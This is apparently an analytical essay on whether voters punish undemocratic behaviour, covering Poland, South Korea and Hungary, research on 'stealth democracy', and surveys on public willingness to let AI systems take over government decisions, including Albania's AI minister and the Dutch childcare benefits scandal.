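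Many younger voters seem to have rejected whoever was in power. In the first round, only 24% of the youngest voters chose either of the two leading candidates, and more than half chose one of two anti-establishment candidates, one on the far right and one on the left. The far-right candidate, Sławomir Mentzen, had about 3 million supporters, and 87% of his supporters who voted in the run-off backed Nawrocki. Even Trzaskowski's voters had mixed motives. TVP Info's *Wybory prezydenckie. CBOS zbadał motywacje wyborców* ("Presidential election: CBOS studied voters' motivations") reports that 28% mentioned his competence, education and worldliness, and 21% said his views were close to theirs.

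Tusk's government had also disappointed people. It had promised 100 policies in its first 100 days but had fully carried out only 17 of them by December 2025, according to Pulse-Z's *The Great Awakening*. Disagreements inside the coalition explain part of this, as does the veto power of the previous president, Andrzej Duda, a Law and Justice ally. Haughton and colleagues had warned in 2024 that a new government looks weak if it respects the powers of officials left over from the old one, and that voters may punish it.

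### Martial law in South Korea

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. South Korea had last been under martial law more than four decades earlier, during a military dictatorship. Soldiers tried to seal off parliament. Lawmakers got past them and voted the decree down, and Yoon lifted it within hours. Parliament impeached Yoon that month, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, which led to an election on 3 June.

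Koreans could watch soldiers entering parliament on live television, so they did not need to follow legal news to know what had happened. Lee Jae-myung, the opposition candidate, had been one of the lawmakers who evaded the cordons. Dawn's *Lee Jae-myung rides anti-martial law wave to South Korea’s presidency* reports that Lee called the election "judgement day" for martial law and for the failure of Yoon's party to distance itself from it.

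Lee won with about 49.4% of the vote, but Kim Moon-soo, the candidate of Yoon's People Power Party, received 41.15%, according to The Young Reporter (2025). Yoon had won 48.6% in 2022, so the party lost 7.4 points, or about 15% of its earlier share. Some of that loss would probably have happened without martial law, because Yoon was already unpopular and the party had badly lost the April 2024 parliamentary election.

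Lee Jae-myung's share of the vote rose by less than 2 points from 2022, when he narrowly lost to Yoon. Many of the voters who left the People Power Party seem to have chosen Lee Jun-seok, a former leader of that party who ran for a small reform party and won 8.34%. He and Kim, the People Power Party's candidate, together won 49.5%, marginally more than Lee Jae-myung. Not all of Lee Jun-seok's voters would otherwise have supported Kim, but his candidacy gave conservatives a way to reject Yoon's party without voting for the left.

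Older voters shifted more than the totals suggest. *S. Korea chose new leader, but the vote shift is subtle* reports exit polls that put Kim ahead by less than 1 point among people in their sixties, a group Yoon had won by 32 points in 2022. Some of that 31-point shift comes from people who were in their late fifties in 2022 and have since turned 60, but they can't explain all of it. Among people aged 70 and over, the conservative lead shrank less, from 41 points to 30.

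Gallup Korea interviewed 1,003 voters in the two days after the election. The most common reason Lee Jae-myung's voters gave for choosing him was the need to pass judgment on martial law and end the "insurrection" (27%), ahead of competence (17%), according to Asia Business Daily's *Reasons for Voting for President Lee Jaemyung*. But most of them had probably supported Lee in 2022 too, so the poll is weak evidence of why the others changed their minds. Kim's voters did not necessarily approve of martial law. Lee faced several criminal trials, and a conservative could condemn what Yoon did and still think Lee would be worse.

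Martial law in South Korea is a good test of whether voters punish a violation of democratic principles more when they can't miss it. The governing party lost no more support afterward than Law and Justice, which lost 8.2 points after slowly eroding democracy in Poland. The comparison is rough because much else differed between the two countries, but it suggests that greater visibility alone would not have turned most of Law and Justice's supporters against it.

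The big difference between South Korea and Poland was in how institutions responded. Yoon's decree was a specific act that parliament could vote down and the court could judge, and both were still independent enough to do so. By the time Koreans voted, the decree had ended six months earlier and Yoon had been removed from office. In Poland, the government was gradually taking over the institutions that should have stopped it, so more depended on voters.

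### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

Hungary depended on voters to protect its democracy for even longer. In 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won just over half the vote but more than two-thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution without other parties' support. It adopted a new constitution, cut the number of seats in parliament from 386 to 199, redrew the districts and filled the Constitutional Court with judges it chose. Business owners friendly to the government bought much of the private press.

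| Election | Fidesz's share of the party-list vote | Fidesz's share of seats |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 52.7% | 68% |
| 2014 | 44.9% | 67% |
| 2018 | 49.3% | 67% |
| 2022 | 54.1% | 68% |
| 2026 | 38.6% | 26% |

In 2014 Fidesz's vote share fell by nearly 8 points, a larger drop than the democratic penalty in most candidate-choice experiments, but the party kept its two-thirds majority. The new electoral rules had made Fidesz much less likely to lose power when it lost voters. The opposition was also divided, and because the system mostly rewards the largest party, Fidesz could win many districts with less than half the vote.

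Hungarians could learn about this from the internet, the remaining independent outlets or the EU's long dispute with the government, but those who relied on state television and local newspapers mostly heard the government's version. In 2022 six opposition parties united behind one candidate, but Fidesz won its largest share of the vote since returning to power.

Fidesz lost the election on 12 April 2026 to Tisza, a centre-right party led by Péter Magyar. Tisza won 53.2% of the party-list vote and 141 of the 199 seats, on a record turnout of 79%. Tisza had never contested a national parliamentary election before, according to PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026). Orbán conceded that night.

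After the 2022 election, inflation rose, passing 25% in early 2023, and the economy then barely grew. In February 2024 Hungary's president, a Fidesz politician, resigned after pardoning a man who had helped cover up child abuse. Magyar had belonged to the Fidesz elite and had once been married to its justice minister. He broke with the party during that scandal, accused it of corruption and spent the next two years touring small towns. Conservatives could vote for him without adopting left-wing views, so they had less to give up by switching than they would have in 2022.

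Fidesz, by contrast, had done most of the damage to the courts and the press before its victories in 2018 and 2022, so that damage can't easily explain why voters removed the party in 2026 and not earlier. Prices, the scandal and a better opponent fit the timing more closely. The damage may still have contributed, because a government that few journalists or prosecutors can challenge has more room for corruption, and Hungarians who voted against corruption were voting against one result of that damage.

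### How much turnout could explain

A governing party's share of the vote can fall because its supporters leave or because additional people vote for someone else. We can calculate the most that the second effect could explain by assuming that the party kept exactly as many votes as last time and every additional vote went to its opponents.

| | Previous share | Share if it had kept all its votes | Actual share |
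|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 2019 to 2023 | 43.6% | about 37% | 35.4% |
| South Korea, 2022 to 2025 | 48.6% | about 47% | 41.2% |
| Hungary, 2022 to 2026 | 54.1% | about 48% | 38.6% |

Higher turnout could account for most of the fall in Poland, very little of it in South Korea, and at most 6 of the 15.5 points in Hungary. Fidesz's total dropped from about 3.06 million votes to 2.46 million. Some of those lost supporters had died or stayed at home, but many must have switched to Tisza. It won about 1.4 million more votes than the united opposition had in 2022, while only about 700,000 more people voted.

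The calculation uses net totals, so it misses old supporters whom Law and Justice replaced with new ones, as seems to have happened. Even so, the calculation makes the Polish election weaker evidence that voters will abandon a party they like over undemocratic behaviour. Most of the people who defeated Law and Justice had probably never been attached to it. Many new Polish voters had to decide only whether to vote, unlike the voters in Graham and Svolik's model.

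Hungarian voters did abandon the governing party, but after 16 years of its rule and with other strong reasons to do so. The best evidence that voters punish undemocratic behaviour itself comes from South Korea, where Yoon's declaration of martial law ended his presidency and was the reason Lee's voters gave most often for their choice. Even so, Yoon's party kept about 85% of its vote.

### Whether the damage could still be undone

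South Korea had the least to repair, because the decree lasted only hours and left no new judges or laws in place. Poland has had much more trouble. Tusk's government quickly replaced the managers of public television and took one of its news channels off the air, which critics said was the same behaviour it had promised to end. It also needs new laws to repair the courts, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes three-fifths of parliament, or 276 votes if every member is present, and the coalition won 248 seats.

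Nawrocki has used that veto repeatedly. In February 2026 he blocked a bill that would have restored judges' power to elect the members of the council that helps appoint judges, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Prezydent zawetował reformę Krajowej Rady Sądownictwa. Co dalej z polskimi sądami?* (2026) ("The president vetoed reform of the judicial council. What next for Polish courts?"). Notes from Poland's *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges* (2026) reports another veto on 1 December, more than three years after voters voted Law and Justice out of power.

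The government now wants the constitutional tribunal to help it get around the veto. 김 (2026), in *이러려고 사법 장악했나* ("Is this why they took over the judiciary?"), reports that the tribunal recently shifted from the president's side to the government's. Supporters believe the government is using a lawful court to restore the rule of law, while opponents believe it has captured the tribunal just as Law and Justice did. Haughton and colleagues point out that such doubts could help Law and Justice return to office, because the party can then present its next changes to the courts as a restoration.

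Magyar does not have this problem. Gizińska (2026), in *Elections in Hungary*, notes that the electoral system rewards the winning party. In 2026 that system, which Orbán's party designed, gave Tisza 71% of the seats. The president whom Fidesz had installed left office in July, and parliament elected Tisza's nominee in August. Hungary took much longer than Poland to change its government, but the new government can replace the kinds of laws that Tusk cannot. It can also rewrite the constitution without any other party's support, as Fidesz did after 2010.

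## Citizens who would rather not be involved in politics

Nearly four in ten eligible Poles didn't vote in 2019, when Law and Justice kept its majority, so they weren't trading democratic principles for a party's policies. Some people find politics dull or unpleasant and would like to leave it to someone competent. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse argued in *Stealth Democracy* (2002) that a large share of Americans feel this way.

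The term "stealth democracy" comes from stealth aircraft, which rarely show up on radar although everyone knows they exist. Citizens in a stealth democracy keep the power to hold leaders to account but expect to use it rarely. The rest of the time, decision-makers who have nothing to gain personally run the government, and nobody has to watch them.

### The focus groups and the survey

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse held eight focus groups around the United States in 1997. Theiss-Morse (2002), in *The Perils of Voice and the Desire for Stealth Democracy*, quotes a participant, Carol, who had once gone to a city council meeting because a class required it. She said she no longer went because it was cold out and *Wheel of Fortune* was on.

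In spring 1998 Gallup surveyed a national sample for the two researchers. Four statements from that survey became the standard index of support for stealth democracy. The first two percentages below come from Theiss-Morse's account. The last two come from *Who Wants To Deliberate—And Why?* (Neblo, Esterling and colleagues, 2010), the main challenge to the theory.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
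| Elected officials would help more if they would "stop talking and just take action on important problems" | 86% |
| What people call compromise in politics is really just selling out one's principles | 60% |
| Government would run better if it left decisions to successful business people | 32% |
| Government would run better if it left decisions to unelected, independent experts instead of politicians or the people | 31% |

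According to the Wilson Center's *Stealth Democracy*, a summary of a discussion with the two researchers, 47% would hand decisions to business people, experts or both.

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse trace these answers to a mistaken belief that Americans mostly want the same things. In their survey, 80% thought Americans widely agreed on the country's most important problem, but only 6.5% named the most common answer, crime. People who believe that everyone agrees see governing as a management job and conclude that politicians who argue must be after something for themselves.

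This would also explain why so many people tell pollsters they want more referendums. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse think these people mainly want to stop politicians from enriching themselves, much as a child may care less about getting a privilege than about a sibling getting it. They would not want a dictator, who could take advantage of them even more easily, but they would give a lot of freedom to anyone they trusted not to profit from it.

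Hibbing and Theiss-Morse cite the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. Power moved from Congress and the states towards the president, the military and appointed officials, yet three in four Americans approved of Congress and trust in government reached its highest level in forty years. This is weak evidence, because people usually rally round their government after an attack, and the two researchers accept that patriotism was the main cause. They call their evidence as a whole suggestive rather than conclusive. They also don't think stealth democracy would work very well, since people disagree about what is good for the country.

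### Giving up a say without wanting to win

Partisans who tolerate undemocratic behaviour want their own side to win, while stealth democrats have no favourite side and give up influence over decisions to avoid the effort and the quarrelling. An acceptable rival candidate might win back the partisans, but would have little effect on people who don't want to follow the contest at all.

A simple calculation shows what might bring such a person back. Suppose that taking part in politics costs someone c in time and irritation. Let s be how much is at stake for them, and p the chance that taking part changes the outcome. They take part only if

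p × s > c

Corruption raises s, because dishonest politicians do more damage, but it may lower p, because they are less likely to listen. Suppose c is 2, and s is 10 when politics is clean and 30 when it is corrupt. A person who always has a 10% chance of making a difference gets 1 from taking part in clean politics and 3 from taking part in corrupt politics, so they take part only when politics is corrupt. Another person's chance falls from 30% in clean politics to 5% in corrupt politics. Taking part is worth 3 to them when politics is clean and 1.5 when it is corrupt, so they take part only when it is clean.

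Hibbing and Theiss-Morse believe that most Americans are like the first person. Neblo and colleagues believe that most are like the second.

### Would people take part if politics were cleaner?

In September 2008, Neblo's team asked 404 Americans whether they would be more or less interested in getting involved if self-serving officials and special interests had less influence on politics, and then asked the same question about more influence. About 62% said they would be more interested if that influence fell and less interested if it grew. Only 8% showed the opposite pattern, which the stealth theory predicts, and 30% gave the same answer to both questions.

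The ratio of nearly eight to one is impressive, but people can easily say they would take part in a better world when they don't have to do it. Respondents also saw both questions on one screen, always in the same order, which may have encouraged them to give opposite answers.

Two studies from 2006 came closer to testing a real decision. The first was a survey that described a session where citizens would discuss public issues, and 83% of respondents were at least somewhat interested in attending. The researchers randomly varied the details of the session. Interest was higher if a member of Congress would be there or if attendees would receive $25, but there was no clear difference between an hour-long session and a day-long one, which suggests that many respondents weren't thinking very hard about what attending would involve.

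The second study offered random samples of citizens from 13 congressional districts a real chance to discuss immigration online with their own member of Congress. Participants had to complete four surveys, read background material and be free for an hour at a set time. Of those asked, 65% agreed in principle. The researchers then invited a random part of this group to a session, and 34% of those invited attended.

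Together these figures imply that about 22% of people would attend if everyone were invited. That is far below 83% and supports the view that most people have other things to do, but it is still a large share for an hour on immigration policy. Lower-income people were more willing to take part, although they usually participate less in ordinary politics. Among participants, 96% said they would like to do it again.

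The stealth theory also implies that people who trust the government should be content to leave it alone. In this study, they were more willing to take part than people who did not trust it. People who scored high on the stealth index were also more willing, but among those who agreed to take part, high scorers were no more likely to turn up. Neblo and colleagues infer that many of these people had given up on politicians and changed their minds when a politician asked for their opinion.

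Theiss-Morse warns that asking people what they want can backfire. In an experiment she ran with Hibbing, people who told a self-interested decision-maker what they wanted were angrier about the result than people who had no say. This suggests that consultation will put people off if they conclude that the decision-maker has ignored them. It doesn't contradict Neblo's findings, since the members of Congress seemed to be listening.

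### What agreement with the index means

Neblo's team also put the four statements to respondents, but added the option to neither agree nor disagree and a second set of statements praising debate, compromise and elected government.

| Subject | Agreed with the original statement | Agreed with the opposite statement |
|---|---|---|
| Debate among politicians | 66% | 92% |
| Compromise | 43% | 83% |
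| Running government like a business | 18% | 73% |
| Leaving decisions to unelected experts | 13% | 80% |

At least 58% must have agreed both that politicians should stop talking and that they should debate things thoroughly. These views can be consistent, because a person can value debate and think most of what goes on in Congress is a poor example of it. Support for experts fell to less than half its 1998 level, mainly because people without a firm view no longer had to choose a side.

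Follow-up interviews showed that many people who had agreed with the statement about business people meant that business people would make good candidates for office. These respondents disliked the idea of oil executives writing energy policy. Bengtsson (2012), in *Citizens' Perceptions of Political Processes*, also criticises the statements, calling them "very colourful" and pointing out that they don't make respondents choose between forms of government.

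Muhlberger (2018), in an article also called *Stealth Democracy*, points out a more basic gap in the evidence. According to the theory, people want to keep the power to step in, but the survey questions don't establish this. Someone who wants experts to decide and also wants to be able to dismiss them gives the same answer as someone who would be happy never to vote again.

Muhlberger suspects that many are closer to the second type. In a study of 568 residents of Pittsburgh and 99 young Canadians who took part in organised discussions, people with authoritarian attitudes, such as a belief in unquestioning obedience, were much more likely to hold stealth democracy views. Those views weakened after the discussions. If they were a settled preference for being left alone, discussing public policy should not have weakened them so easily.

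### Later surveys in Finland, Britain and the United States

Finnish election surveys have for years asked people whether they agree that independent experts would handle the country's affairs better than politicians and citizens. *What Kind of Democracy Do the People Want?* (Rapeli and Strandberg, 2024) reports how many agreed.

| Year | Agreed |
|---|---|
| 2007 | 34.6% |
| 2011 | 17.1% |
| 2015 | 35.6% |
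| 2019 | 40.4% |

The 2011 figure is hard to explain as a real change in opinion, since support halved and then doubled again. The survey that year asked more questions than usual about how political decisions should be made, and people may answer differently after thinking about the alternatives. Excluding 2011, support rose slowly, but supporters remained a minority.

Finns who wanted experts to decide were also more likely to want referendums and citizens' discussions, which would be odd if they mainly wanted to be left alone. Research summarised by Rapeli and Strandberg found that people in Britain with stealth views also tended to favour referendums. Perhaps these people would welcome almost any alternative to their current politicians, as Neblo's team would expect. But in both countries, support for stealth democracy was highest among people who knew little about politics and weren't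 interested in it, which fits the original theory better.

In an American survey of 1,500 people in November 2018, stealth democrats looked more partisan. The survey, reported in *Are Stealth Democrats Really Committed to Democracy?* (2022), used three of the four original statements and left out the one about business people because it might have made respondents think of Donald Trump. The researchers also asked about leaders who would "bend the rules" for people like the respondent, attack rivals' reputations or shut down hostile news organisations.

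Support for rule-bending leaders predicted support for stealth democracy far better than dislike of political argument did. Other things being equal, the strongest supporters of these leaders scored 0.38 higher on the 0-to-1 stealth index than the strongest opponents. The difference between people who were most and least uncomfortable with political argument was only 0.08. Among people who opposed rule-bending leaders, discomfort with argument didn't increase support for stealth democracy.

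So some people who say that politicians should stop talking and act may want a politician who acts for their side, which would make them similar to the partisans in Graham and Svolik's experiment. The survey probably exaggerates the overlap, because agreeing always counted as the less democratic answer in both sets of questions, and people who tend to agree with whatever they read would score high on both. The study also can't show whether the stealth democrats of 1998 felt the same way.

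### When to use a power held in reserve

Even citizens who want to keep the power to step in may not know when to use it. In an invented example, a government begins to take over the courts, and voters can still remove it fairly easily for the next four years. Each year, a person who follows politics has a 50% chance of realising what is happening, and a person who doesn't has a 10% chance. The first person has about a 94% chance of realising in time (1 − 0.5⁴), and the second has about a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴).

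Most people sensibly rely on others to warn them, since nobody can follow everything. Journalists, judges and opposition politicians can watch the government full-time, but a leader who wants to escape control often targets them first, as Erdoğan and Orbán did. Warnings from these groups also sound like the bickering that stealth democrats dislike. Opposition parties accuse governments of abuses all the time, and a person who thinks that all reasonable people agree will probably attribute even a serious accusation to self-interest.

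Stealth democrats may also look for the wrong signs. They want to stop politicians from enriching themselves, so they would notice a bribe. But they might see a leader who takes no bribes and pushes laws through without debate as an improvement. In the seven-country European survey, passing laws without debate was one of the violations that reduced support for candidates least.

A reserve power should therefore work better against a sudden, obvious abuse, such as martial law in South Korea, than against gradual changes like those in Poland and Hungary. Regular elections help because they give people a reason to pay attention every few years without having to decide when. But more attention is not a complete solution, since loyal partisans may excuse what they see. Theiss-Morse would rather have schools teach students that ordinary people disagree for good reasons, using simulations in which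 students have to reach a decision together. People who learned this might be less likely to dismiss a warning just because it came from a politician.

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse worried that people would take the first chance to switch to "government by autopilot", and thought distrust of politicians was the main thing stopping them. If so, citizens would watch least closely when they believed the honest officials or AI systems in charge had nothing to gain. Neblo's findings suggest the opposite, because people who trusted the government were more willing to spend an hour talking to it.

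## Whether people would give AI control of government for better results

An AI system has no career ambitions and can't take a bribe, so it might appeal to people who want honest government without following politics. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested how people in the United Kingdom react to the idea of AI taking over official work. The prospect of faster service made them trust the government more but also made them feel they were losing control. After reading how that control could disappear, most wanted less AI.

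### Tax returns, welfare claims and bail

The 1,198 participants each read three descriptions, about checking tax returns, approving welfare benefits and deciding which defendants get bail, and imagined that their country worked that way. They saw one of five versions of each description, chosen at random. In the first, officials do the work by hand, slowly and with occasional mistakes. In the second, AI does much of it, faster and more consistently. The other three describe the same benefits of AI and add a problem.

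After each description, participants rated their trust in the government and their sense that people were losing control over its decisions, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What participants read | Trust in government | Felt loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| The same, but the government now depends on the AI and has lost the expertise to check it | 2.70 | 5.43 |
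| The same, but people can hardly challenge a decision | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| The same, but nobody can tell how the AI decides | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Describing AI with only benefits raised trust by half a point. It also raised the sense of lost control by about a third of a point, though the description mentioned no loss of control. Adding any of the three problems lowered trust by more than the benefits had raised it.

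Participants also said whether the government should use more AI, less AI or about the same amount. Of those who had read about human officials, 45.4% wanted more. Only 23% of those who had read about AI with benefits wanted more, perhaps because the government described to them already used as much AI as they wanted. In the three versions with a problem, between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted less.

Wuttke and colleagues never asked participants to choose between faster service and control, so their results don't show how much control people would give up for faster service. The welfare descriptions come closest to such a trade, because the AI cut a wait of four to six weeks to a few days. When participants read about these benefits together with dependence on AI or the difficulty of appealing, they trusted the government only about 0.2 points less than when officials did the work, a difference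 that could be due to chance. But their sense of lost control was still more than a point higher, and the researchers' model implies that most of them wanted less AI.

The descriptions probably make opposition look stronger than it is, because they present the harm as having already happened. In one, the tax office has become a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus" in which staff approve the AI's decisions without checking them. Few people would support such an office even if it used no AI. A citizen deciding whether to accept a new system faces only a risk of that outcome, and may think the risk is small.

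The participants also learned about the benefits and the problems within minutes of each other. In practice, the benefits are likely to come first. For example, tax refunds might arrive sooner, and the government might let experienced staff go to save money. Years later, someone might find an error that nobody left in the office can explain. Wuttke and colleagues call this "failure by success". People might object as strongly as the participants did, but by then it could be too late to go back.

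### Delegating a task and losing the power to correct it

A government can use AI for a task without losing control of the task. A city that lets an AI system rank housing applications has only delegated the work as long as its officials can still correct the system. If they keep the legal right to correct it but no longer have the staff or knowledge to do so, they have lost control, even though nobody decided to give it up.

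Suppose the system saves the city €3 million a year, but each year there is a 10% chance that it develops a serious fault, which costs residents €20 million for every year it goes uncorrected. If officials can fix a fault within a year, the expected cost is 10% of €20 million, or €2 million a year, which is less than the savings. If a repair takes five years because the people who understood the work have left, the expected cost is 10% of €100 million, or €10 million a year, which is more than the savings. A person could sensibly accept the system in the first case and reject it in the second, even though it makes the same mistakes in both. A survey question about whether AI should rank housing applications would not distinguish between the two cases.

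Keeping a human formally in charge may not do much to preserve human control. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* (Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi, 2024) describes a Polish system that recommended how to allocate resources to get people into work. Clerks were supposed to review its recommendations but questioned fewer than 1% of them. They may have stopped checking, or the recommendations may nearly always have been right. Inspectors could find out by inserting deliberately bad recommendations and counting how many the clerks caught.

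### How much authority people would accept

People are more willing to let AI advise politicians than replace them. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) compared three ways of setting the European Union's budget in an experiment with 572 people: by EU institutions alone (the existing arrangement), by an AI system alone, or by the institutions with the help of AI. Participants considered the AI system illegitimate when it decided alone. They thought citizens had the most influence when the institutions decided alone, but they rated the joint arrangement just as highly for its process and results.

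König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government and politics*, found a similar pattern among 1,115 Germans, who rated six uses of AI on a five-point scale. The uses ranged from routine office work to making decisions in place of politicians and running for election. Support fell as the AI's authority grew, and only routine office work scored above the midpoint. About 10% of respondents were neutral or favourable towards AI replacing politicians.

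König also asked what kind of democracy these people wanted. Whether they accepted AI in offices or as an adviser depended mostly on how they felt about AI in general, and little on their views of democracy. But people who valued open disagreement and the right to contest decisions were less willing to let AI replace politicians. People who wanted experts to govern were no more willing than anyone else, although many writers describe government by AI as rule by experts. People who thought politicians should be left to get on with governing were more willing. This view is close to stealth democracy, so some people who don't want to watch politicians may not mind AI governing instead.

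*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets et al., 2024) reports three studies in which British respondents wanted AI to have much less influence than politicians, experts or citizens. They preferred AI to give advice, and found it more suitable for decisions that don't divide people ideologically. According to *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024), more than 60% of the respondents would approve of giving AI 25% of the weight in a decision and politicians 75%.

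A quarter of the weight may sound like advice, but it can decide the result. Suppose a council approves any project that scores at least 50 out of 100. Its politicians give a new bus line an average of 55 and its AI system gives it 20. The combined score is

0.75 × 55 + 0.25 × 20 = 46.25

so the council rejects a bus line that its politicians wanted. If the system only gave advice, they could read its objections and build the line anyway. The respondents who approved of the 25% share may not have thought about this, and approving of it doesn't tell us whether they would let politicians reduce the share later.

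### Why some polls find much more support

The most widely reported polls on this subject come from IE University in Spain. In 2021, about half of the Europeans it surveyed seemed willing to give AI seats in parliament. König and Gudiño's team describe the wording of this poll and an earlier one by the university, so both can be compared with other results.

| What people answered | Where | Result |
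|---|---|---|
| Whether to have fewer members of parliament and give their seats to an AI | Spain, 2021 | 65% in favour |
| The same question | Germany, 2021 | About 45% in favour |
| Whether to let AI make important decisions about running the country | Eight European countries, 2019 | 25% in favour |
| Whether AI should replace politicians | Germany (König's survey) | About 10% neutral or in favour |

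Support drops from about 45% to at most 10% between the two German surveys. König points out that the 2021 question combined two proposals, and many people like the idea of a smaller parliament. Respondents couldn't support one proposal and reject the other, so someone tired of politicians could say yes without much interest in AI. The surveys differ in other ways too, but a fair number of those who said yes in 2021 probably didn't want AI to govern them.

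The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that runs international surveys called Global Dialogues, has asked people whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. The question compares the quality of decisions but leaves out whether anyone could overrule or dismiss the decision-maker. Someone can therefore say yes and still want the representatives to stay in charge.

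Survey questions can also mention a benefit but no cost. In a Danish survey, a third of respondents would let AI decide instantly whether they could have a building permit, and a fifth would use it for a medical diagnosis, according to the University of Southern Denmark's *Danes' support for AI in their interactions with the public sector*. Many people who have waited months for a permit would like an instant answer, but they might feel differently if it meant giving up the right to have an official review a refusal.

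Still, politicians who ignore what an AI is for can't rely on objective evidence of its benefits to persuade citizens, according to *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, a study that includes evidence from Germany.

The few elections involving AI candidates suggest that support in surveys doesn't translate into votes. In Tama, a Tokyo suburb of about 150,000 people, a candidate who campaigned as an "AI Mayor" received 4,013 votes in 2018 but only 516 in 2022. Gudiño and colleagues mention similar projects in New Zealand, Russia and Denmark that attracted publicity but few votes. But these results are weak evidence of how voters view AI, because minor candidates with a novel idea usually lose, and none of these candidates offered a system that had already governed well somewhere.

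*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey experiment that asked people to weigh different priorities against each other. It was run in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Respondents in all seven countries strongly supported regulation. This doesn't establish how much they value the power to correct AI, because people can want rules against biased or dangerous AI and still be happy to let a well-regulated system make decisions that nobody can reverse.

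### When the alternative is a government people distrust

A voter's opinion of AI may depend on which politicians it would replace. Gur and colleagues surveyed 703 Jewish Israelis in April 2023, during mass protests against the right-wing government's plan to weaken the courts. The centre and left mostly opposed the government, and the right mostly supported it.

| Average answer | Centre and left | Right |
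|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the government (0–100) | 11.6 | 48.8 |
| Warmth towards AI (0–100) | 58.2 | 49.9 |
| Fear of harm from the government's decisions (1–6) | 4.58 | 3.42 |
| Fear of harm from AI's decisions (1–6) | 2.94 | 3.32 |
| Support for using AI in government decisions (1–6) | 3.14 | 2.85 |

People in the centre and on the left felt five times as warm towards AI as towards their government, and feared AI much less. They also supported AI in government more than people on the right did, but their average support was 3.14, below the midpoint of 3.5. So even people who were frightened of their government did not, on the whole, want AI to make government decisions.

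Among centrist and left-wing respondents, those who felt less able to influence politics were more supportive of AI. They may have felt they had little control left to lose. If so, a government that ignores its citizens could make them more willing to accept a system that nobody controls. However, the survey covered only one point in time, and left-wing Israelis may be more open to new technology. Gur and colleagues suggest repeating the survey in other countries and political situations, and doing so under a left-wing government would provide an especially useful comparison.

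Distrust of government doesn't always increase support for AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a study in Thailand in which trust in government AI depended largely on trust in the government. Distrust could increase support in some studies and reduce it in others if people had different systems in mind. Someone who distrusts the government has no reason to trust an AI system that the government chose and runs, but might welcome one that limits what ministers can do.

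People may also become more critical of human officials once they think of AI as an alternative. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a study in which people estimated how likely they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job. Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, said people may start to question whether human decisions are always best. An applicant who expects a prejudiced interviewer could reasonably prefer an AI system, even one that can't explain its decisions.

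People may value control for its own sake or only for what it gets them. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money through a tedious task and paid 30% of it in tax. The tax went to one of ten organisations, which a computer picked at random unless participants paid a small amount for a say. The more influence they could have, the more they were willing to pay. But most expected, correctly, that the others would vote for organisations they found acceptable too. Engel and co-authors concluded that participants wanted a say mainly to get the money to the right organisation.

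If most citizens think this way, they might give up their say to an AI system that reliably did what they wanted. The experiment doesn't show that they would, because its alternative to voting was a lottery rather than a competent decision-maker, and it lasted only one session. Over ten years, a citizen's wishes may change, or the AI system may stop serving those wishes, and then a say would be worth having again. Wuttke and colleagues' participants felt a loss of control even when AI brought them only benefits, so at least some people seem to care about more than the result.

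### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would be the minister for public procurement, which covers the contracts the state awards to private companies. Rama promised that this would make procurement entirely free of corruption. Diella was already a virtual assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain official documents.

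The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human politician remained answerable for it. Legally, this transferred less power than the title "minister" suggested. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional and protested when parliament approved the new cabinet.

In December 2025, a court put the director and deputy director of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected bid-rigging. The investigation concerned people's conduct, not Diella's decisions, but it shows why replacing a minister with AI may not end corruption. People still decide what a contract is for, which companies qualify and what information the system receives. An official who wants a friend's company to win can write requirements that no other company meets, and an AI system that applied them correctly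 would then choose the friend's company.

Albania's AI minister is better evidence of what a politician thought would appeal to voters than of whether voters would accept an AI minister in exchange for clean government. In a country where many people expect officials to take bribes, Rama presented the lack of a human minister as an advantage. But nobody gave voters that choice. His party had won the parliamentary election four months before the announcement. A later victory wouldn't show that voters accepted the trade either, since they would also be voting on prices, migration and membership of the European Union.

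### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands held an election after an automated system had harmed people. For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It ordered many to repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros, over small paperwork mistakes. Families lost their homes, and some lost custody of their children.

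An algorithm helped select which applications officials should investigate, and it treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials reviewed the high-scoring applications but couldn't see why the system had selected them. The parents struggled to find out what they had done wrong. Formally, humans made the decisions and courts could overturn them, yet it took more than a decade for journalists, lawyers and a few members of parliament to force the government to admit what had happened.

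Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Two months later, Rutte's party came first in the general election, rising from 33 to 34 of the 150 seats. The four governing parties together went from 76 seats to 78. The Socialist Party fell from 14 seats to 9, though one of its members had done much to expose the scandal.

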